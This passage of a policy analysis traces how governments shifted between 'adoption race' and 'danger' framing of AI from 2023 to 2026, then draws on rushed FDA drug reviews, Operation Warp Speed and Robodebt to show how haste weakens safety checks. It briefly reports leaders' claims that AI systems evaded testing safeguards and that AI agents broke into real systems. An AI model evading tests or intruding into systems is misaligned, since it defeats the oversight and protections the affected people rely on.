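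Kraus gives no word counts for the earlier texts to compare with that zero, so the article shows a change of emphasis but not its size. The documents also had different purposes. A code of conduct for developers will naturally discuss testing more than a plan to help small businesses use AI, and the leaders did not repeal the code when they issued the plan. Kraus used to work for the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for safety rules, and may have been more inclined than others to see a retreat.

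2023 looks like the exception in the longer history that the same article covers. From 2016 to 2018, G7 governments wrote mostly about AI's benefits, with some attention to bias and accountability. Their concern rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, then fell. The United States influenced both turns. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, has said that the code of conduct drew heavily on promises companies had made to the Biden White House.

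Apart from strain on power grids, the main risk that the leaders mentioned in the 2025 statement was "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", which frames AI adoption as a need to catch up.

NATO went further the same year. In a summary of its plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, it wrote of winning "the technology adoption race" and accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" as part of moving fast. The plan covers new technologies in general, but it connects race framing with weaker procedures much more directly than any of the G7 texts Kraus discusses.

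### What survived

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. In August 2025, Kraus listed it among the efforts that had survived the change of tone, along with voluntary technical standards, a first dialogue on AI between Britain and China, and joint work by several testing institutes. The report kept "safety" in its title, although two of the best-known institutes dropped the word from their names.

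The network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its methods but not their purpose. Its work has continued after the renaming. Members have tested models together, which shows whether two laboratories get the same result from the same model. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that governments and companies meeting in Paris in November 2026 agreed to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models, based partly on the network's work.

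Some of the most practical cooperation is between pairs of countries. Britain and Canada started a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) reports that they renewed it in October 2026 as a partnership on AI security, with plans for shared standards, coordinated evaluations and perhaps staff exchanges. They will send sensitive findings through the intelligence channels they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, so the public will not see those findings.

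### September 2026: danger framing returns

On 21 September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, which Finland and Norway had organised. Its text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is almost pure danger framing. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and broken into real systems, and that industry and governments "must act now". They made three requests:

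- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory pre-deployment testing and give independent evaluators enough access.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of ability.

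The first request is odd because a company cannot bind itself to testing in any lasting way. Only a legislature can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to ask theirs to do so. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The leaders also did not ask for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Australia, one of the signatories, proposed compulsory evaluation at home seven weeks later, but it had begun moving toward binding rules in July, before the appeal.

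Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek account of his interview with Politico, reports that he left open whether the body should belong to the UN, so that nobody would reject the idea just because of its UN connection. This was apparently a concession to President Trump, who is not fond of the UN.

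None of the four summit hosts signed. Britain's absence was the most surprising, since Britain had started the series and has one of the best-funded testing institutes. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called the absence noticeable, but pointed out that Andy Burnham had used his UN speech to promise British leadership on a global agreement. He may have been saving his effort for the Manchester Compact, or he may have wanted to avoid a text that the United States had not signed, but no document supports either explanation.

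The missing American and Chinese signatures matter more in practice. Kraus cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that in 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China 15%. The 20 signatories together could therefore have had at most a tenth. They can regulate what companies sell in their markets, but most training of frontier models happens outside their jurisdiction.

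### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. After Trump met President Xi Jinping later that week, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. Beijing called the dialogue simply the "China-US AI dialogue", Reuters reported.

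This was partly a return to earlier practice. Biden and Xi had discussed AI several times, agreed on limits to its role in decisions about nuclear weapons, and sent senior officials to talks in Geneva. But Trump's officials had justified much of their AI policy by the need to beat China, and they now had a reason to share information with it. If an AI agent attacks a Chinese bank from an American data centre, the Chinese government needs to know quickly that the US government didn't order the attack. The dialogue shows that race framing does not rule out cooperation on a particular danger, although the two governments agreed only to talk and did not commit to testing or limiting anything.

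### Macron's second Paris text

Macron hosted another meeting on 9 November 2026 and warned of "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). He had called for acceleration 21 months earlier. Since he was president both times, the break-ins by AI agents that summer and the industry's own warnings better explain his new language. This suggests that leaders adjust their framing to events as well as to ideology.

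Six countries signed the resulting text: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, Burnham and Japan's prime minister took part in the discussion, but their governments did not sign. The companies' signatures partly make up for the missing US one, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American.

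Adoption remained part of the argument in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories aimed to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". They applied the word "urgency" to transparency, incident reports and verification. They also listed earlier work they were building on, including the companies' promises from Seoul, the Hiroshima process and the September appeal. The list, which was not meant to be complete, does not mention the summits in Bletchley and Delhi or Macron's own in 2025.

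The commitments are more specific than those of 2023. ABC Color reports that signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers will give qualified outsiders access and build in ways to shut down their systems, while governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. A journalist could check within a year whether the repository exists. But the French campaign group CeSIA told Stanciuc's publication that the text lacks means of enforcement, and it contains no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties.

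### More countries or weaker promises?

Supporters of the adoption summits can argue that a meeting about frontier risks offers little to a government with no frontier companies or testers. A meeting about health care, farming or jobs gives that government a reason to come, and it may then take an interest in safety. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion article, notes that most African countries use frontier models but don't produce them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. Kenya and South Africa signed the September appeal, although African governments' own strategies contain very little about losing control of advanced AI.

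The Bletchley summit counts against this argument, because 28 countries, including some African ones, joined a meeting that was explicitly about danger. A broader agenda was not needed to get them there, though it may have helped to keep them involved. The September appeal includes wording about fair access to AI's benefits, which poorer countries had reason to want. Without a record of the negotiations, nobody can tell whether anyone signed because of that wording.

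Critics reply that the wider agenda weakened the commitments. They can point to Paris in 2025, where the closing statement dealt mainly with ethics, inclusion and sustainability, and where Vance and Macron both treated caution as an obstacle. But the Bletchley signatories had already promised little that anyone could verify, and the firmest results of Seoul survived. The signatures also suggest that precise promises attract fewer governments, whatever the summit is called, because they are harder to keep. Twenty-eight countries signed a shared understanding of risk, but only six had signed the text with a public repository of test results by the day after its launch.

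The more plausible loss is a delay in agreeing on how to evaluate models. Governments set up the network of institutes in May 2024 to make their technical work compatible, but in November 2026 some of them were still promising to establish a common framework for evaluation. The turn towards adoption could have caused part of that delay by drawing ministers' attention elsewhere. The technical difficulty of agreeing on test methods for models that change every few months could also have contributed.

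## What happens to safety checks when governments hurry: evidence from medicines, vaccines and welfare

No published study appears to isolate the effect of urgency framing on AI safety institutions. Researchers would have to compare governments that differed in little except their language, and few governments have such institutions. The nearest attempt is a laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which two players raced to develop AI and chose in each round how safely to do it. Their choices varied with whether they were behind, what the opponent did and how the first round had gone. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data, not by testing a prediction registered in advance. Every player had a rival, so the game cannot show how people behave without a race. The risk also fell on the players themselves,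 whereas an official who skips a test usually endangers other people.

Governments hurried safety checks long before they worried about AI, and some of those cases are well documented. American drug reviews, Covid vaccines and an Australian welfare scheme offer indirect evidence of how haste affects safety checks.

### Deadlines for approving medicines

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Companies and patients complained about the wait, especially people with AIDS, some of whom were dying. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target times of 12 months for an ordinary drug (ten since 1997) and six months for a "priority" drug, one that promised a real improvement. According to KFF Health News' *Medications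 Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA promised to meet the target for 90% of drugs, though no law compelled it to. The agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed the targets. The median review took 26.6 months before the Act and 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

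In a March 2008 study of these deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted how many were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label. The odds ratio for safety withdrawals was 5.5. If 2 in 100 drugs approved at other times were withdrawn, that ratio would mean about 10 in 100 of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. Because withdrawals are rare, the true odds ratio could have been anywhere from 1.3 to almost 28.

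The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, told CTV News that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The link remained, but it rested on only about 24 drugs with severe safety problems, so a few disputed cases could shift it noticeably.

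A larger, later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals since 1950. Once the six-month target existed, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a priority drug still under review in the sixth month as in the fourth. For ordinary drugs, approvals clustered at 12 months while that was the target and at 10 months after Congress shortened it. Before 1992 they did not cluster at either point. The shift from 12 months to 10 is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

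The evidence on safety is less certain. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 on, the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high for those approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when staff settle the wording of the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. A slower review might have approved the same drug, but a hasty label leaves doctors knowing less about whom it could hurt.

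Later work has not settled the dispute. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports a study in the medical journal JAMA of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, which again linked approval near a deadline to more safety problems. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which used the FDA's internal data, found instead that most easily measured facts about a review did not predict later trouble, apart from priority status and an initial boxed warning. One of its authors, Clark Nardinelli, had also signed the FDA's reply in 2008, and by 2017 both sides were defending positions. Nobody seriously disputes that the deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions, and the disagreement is mostly about how much harm they did.

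### Rushing without an official deadline

Drug regulators in other countries also hurry, though their targets differ. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of approvals in a group of European and Asian countries, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Cohen and colleagues knew of no regulator with a calendar-year quota, and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year, but only in Asia. The researchers conclude that officials like to finish pending work before a break.

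Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs approved in other months. The excess was larger in years when December was unusually busy. December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to reach tired reviewers. Adverse-effect reports are poor evidence about any single drug, because the doctor who files one may be wrong about the cause and widely used drugs attract more reports. The American result held after adjusting for how widely each drug was used.

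This study is more relevant to framing than the others because nobody had ordered the December rush. Cohen and colleagues explain why reviewers in a hurry tend to approve drugs rather than reject them. An approval is immediately visible and counts as output, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear, and no one can identify the people a rejection saved. Chief AI officers whose superiors count launches are in a similar position, even if nobody tells them to skip a test.

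Faster review may still have been worth it. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate, using several assumptions, that the December rush causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who lived because a drug arrived sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, less careful review in December might even do good on balance. That would be an odd way to correct excessive caution, though, because it would benefit only the drugs that happened to be under review then.

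The 1992 Act funded the faster reviews it required, and the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. In 2025 the agency tried to review drugs much faster with fewer staff. Its National Priority Voucher scheme promised selected companies a decision within one or two months instead of the usual six to eight, according to The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School asked what corners the FDA would cut to do this. The drug centre had lost nearly 20% of its staff, and its director declined to sign approvals under the scheme, as did the official next in line, who had legal doubts (The Independent, *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*). By November 2026 the FDA had quietly shelved the scheme, according to Liu (2026), *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete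 response letter disclosures*. Its approvals were too few and too recent for anyone to measure their safety.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government was open about its hurry when it announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, promising 300 million doses of a Covid vaccine by January 2021. The programme missed that target by a wide margin, but two vaccines were in use before the end of 2020, even though developing a vaccine had usually taken most of a decade.

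A vaccine normally goes through a small trial for safety, a larger one to find the dose and then a trial on thousands of people to see whether it prevents disease. Companies wait for each result before paying for the next stage, and they seldom build a production line for a vaccine that may fail. Most of this waiting protects their money, and under Operation Warp Speed the US government took over much of that financial risk. Moderna began its large trial while researchers were still following people from its second, and factories made doses that the government would have thrown away if the results had been bad. Pfizer turned down development money but had a $1.95 billion order, payable if its vaccine succeeded.

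| Vaccine | Large trial began | People in the trial | US emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 27 July 2020 | about 43,500 | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | 27 July 2020 | about 30,400 | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | September 2020 | about 44,000 | 27 February 2021 |

The trials were large partly to save time. Researchers had to wait until enough volunteers caught Covid to compare the vaccinated group with the placebo group, and that happens sooner with 40,000 people than with 4,000. The Pfizer result was based on 170 infections, only eight of them in the vaccinated group. High infection rates that autumn shortened the wait. Years of earlier research on related coronaviruses also helped, because it had shown scientists which protein to target.

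Safety checks could still pause vaccine trials and delay authorisation. AstraZeneca's American trial was halted for more than six weeks in September and October 2020 after a volunteer fell ill, and Johnson & Johnson's was halted for about eleven days. On 6 October the FDA told companies that it wanted at least two months of safety data on half of the volunteers, which ruled out authorisation before the presidential election. President Trump called this a "political hit job", but the FDA kept the requirement.

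The FDA had yielded to pressure that spring. On 28 March 2020, with very little evidence, it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had praised, for some hospital patients with Covid. It withdrew the authorisation in June. The White House was impatient for both the drug and the vaccines, so its impatience can't explain why the FDA resisted only over the vaccines. By autumn the FDA had already published a standard for vaccines, large trials were under way, and the chief executives of nine vaccine companies had promised not to seek approval without the trial results.

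Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020 after testing it on 76 volunteers, without waiting for a large trial. A later trial reported that the vaccine worked well, but officials could not have known that when they approved it.

Even a large trial misses rare harm. By the arithmetic used earlier for military testing, if none of 22,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about 1 in 7,000. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused dangerous blood clots far less often than that. US authorities found the clots through monitoring and paused the vaccine in April 2021, after six cases in nearly seven million doses.

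### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on income averaging to issue debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She reports all this correctly. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, and the program spreads it evenly over 26 fortnights. She then appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, so the government tells her she owes money.

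Officials had used averages before, but only as a sign that something might be wrong. They could then ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the person who received the notice had to find old payslips and disprove the debt. This saved a great deal of staff time. The scheme's purpose was to save money, and The Latch, an Australian news site, reported that the government hoped to recover A$4 billion. Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in early 2015, had said the system needed a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

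Lawyers in the social services department had warned in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. An early brief to Morrison said the law would need to change. The proposal that reached the Cabinet omitted that warning and stated that no new law was necessary.

The Robodebt scheme raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts, The Daily Aus reported in *Crude and cruel* (2023). It wrongly recovered over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and the next year it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement. Mothers told the later inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt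 Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Australia had plenty of checks that might have ended this sooner. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examines the part played by government lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner, none of whom stopped it:

- Outside lawyers told the department in 2018 that averaging was unlawful. Officials left the advice in draft.
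- Tribunal members ruled against averaging many times, but the tribunal did not publish these decisions, each covered one person's debt, and the department did not appeal to a level where a ruling would have become public.
- The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials gave a misleading account of the legal position.
- The information commissioner oversaw privacy in the matching of tax and welfare records, which was a poor tool for attacking the arithmetic.

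None of these bodies had to lose its budget for the scheme to survive. On the five measures they might all have looked healthy.

In a passage reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission also found that welfare fraud was minuscule, though ministers of both parties had long given the opposite impression. It called anti-welfare rhetoric "easy populism" and added that culture in the public service "is set from the top down". This is one of the few official inquiries to connect political framing with the failure of a safeguard. The framing was about welfare cheats, not about a race or limited time to act, and the commission treated it as background to the failure, alongside the search for savings and dishonesty by some officials.

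### Removing a check or running it in parallel

All of these governments were in a hurry, most openly in Operation Warp Speed. In practice, the cases differed in whether a bad result could still stop the product in time.

| | What the hurry changed | Resources for checking | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug deadlines after 1992 | Less time for labels and outside advice | Rose, through company fees | Kept, but delay put fees at risk |
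| Voucher reviews, 2025–26 | Review cut to one or two months | Staff fell by nearly a fifth | Kept in law; senior officials refused to sign |
| US Covid vaccines | Stages overlapped, production began early | Rose greatly | Kept, and used twice during trials |
| Robodebt | Officials stopped confirming income first | Cut per case, to save money | Existed on paper; officials evaded it |

Running a check in parallel with other stages costs more, because some of the work will be wasted and someone has to agree in advance to bear that loss, whereas removing a check saves money immediately. A government that cuts the testing budget while claiming only to overlap stages is therefore probably removing checks. The Pentagon's board for waiving non-statutory requirements, for example, has the power to remove checks, and the strategy that created it includes no funding for testers comparable to the money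 spent on Warp Speed.

The drug deadlines are an intermediate case. The FDA kept every required step, but staff rushed some of them. This kind of loss is the hardest to see from outside because the file still contains a label and a signature.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

The rush before a deadline is likely to occur in government AI adoption too, because it depends on how people behave when lateness is visible but errors are not. It would apply to a 30-day target for new military models. It could equally apply to a deadline for safeguards, such as the one American agencies faced in April 2026, since officials can hurry an impact assessment as easily as an approval. The size of the effect does not carry over, because an odds ratio for drug withdrawals can't be used to estimate how many faults a rushed model test would miss.

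The drug studies would also be hard to repeat on AI. Carpenter and his colleagues knew when each drug faced its deadline, and they could count warnings and withdrawals years later because the drug on sale was still the one the FDA had reviewed. A government AI tool may be running on a new model within months. If it then makes mistakes, the cause may be the original test, the update or a change in how staff use it. Most governments also have no database of AI failures comparable to the one for adverse drug reactions.

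Updates also weaken the lesson of Warp Speed. Suppose a full test takes three weeks and the supplier changes the model every four. Testers who start on the day of an update would approve that version only a week before it is replaced. Starting before release, as with military models, would help, but testing would have to continue for as long as the updates did, and one-off emergency funding would not cover that. AI does have one advantage over vaccines, which is that a company can return a model on its own servers to last month's version within hours, while an injection cannot be undone. The company cannot do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

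The lack of an agreed test is the more serious gap. Before the vaccine trials reported, the FDA had said that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective at preventing disease. The companies knew what they had to show, the public could see whether they had shown it, and Trump could not easily change the threshold. There is no comparable threshold for testing whether a frontier model can help build a weapon. Two honest laboratories may choose different tasks and disagree about what counts as a failure, which leaves much more room for an impatient minister to call the result inconclusive and go ahead. Extra money can shorten a trial when the test is already agreed, but for AI some of the money would have to be spent on working out what the test should be.

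Some parts of the vaccine approach do transfer to AI testing. Governments can pay for testers' time before they know whether they will need it, as they can with vaccine factories. The 30,000 field trials would take 600 days at one military range, but 60 days at ten. Hiring would also help, since Brookings found that staff shortages were among the main obstacles to adoption and safety rules were not.

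Robodebt is the closest match for ordinary government AI, and it is slightly alarming that such a simple program lasted four years. It did not learn or change, and anybody with a payslip and a calculator could show the error. A language model that misjudged one disability claim in fifty, for different reasons each time, would be much harder for a claimant to challenge. The lack of an agreed technical standard for evaluating models matters less here, because the Social Security Act already set the test that Robodebt failed. A benefits office can ask whether the law permits a decision before it asks how accurate the software is. According to APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the Robodebt commission recommended that proposals for new policies include the legal advice behind them. That requirement would work for AI even without such a standard.

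We can learn much less from Robodebt about testing institutes or frontier models, and the sample is biased because governments hold inquiries into hurried schemes that failed, not those that went well. But the inquiry could obtain internal evidence that nobody has yet obtained for the AI cases. It heard 115 witnesses over 46 days, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), and issued 180 notices demanding documents. Without its power to demand evidence, we would have only the public record from 2015, which contains a budget measure and some tough speeches about welfare but no sign that a lawyer had objected.
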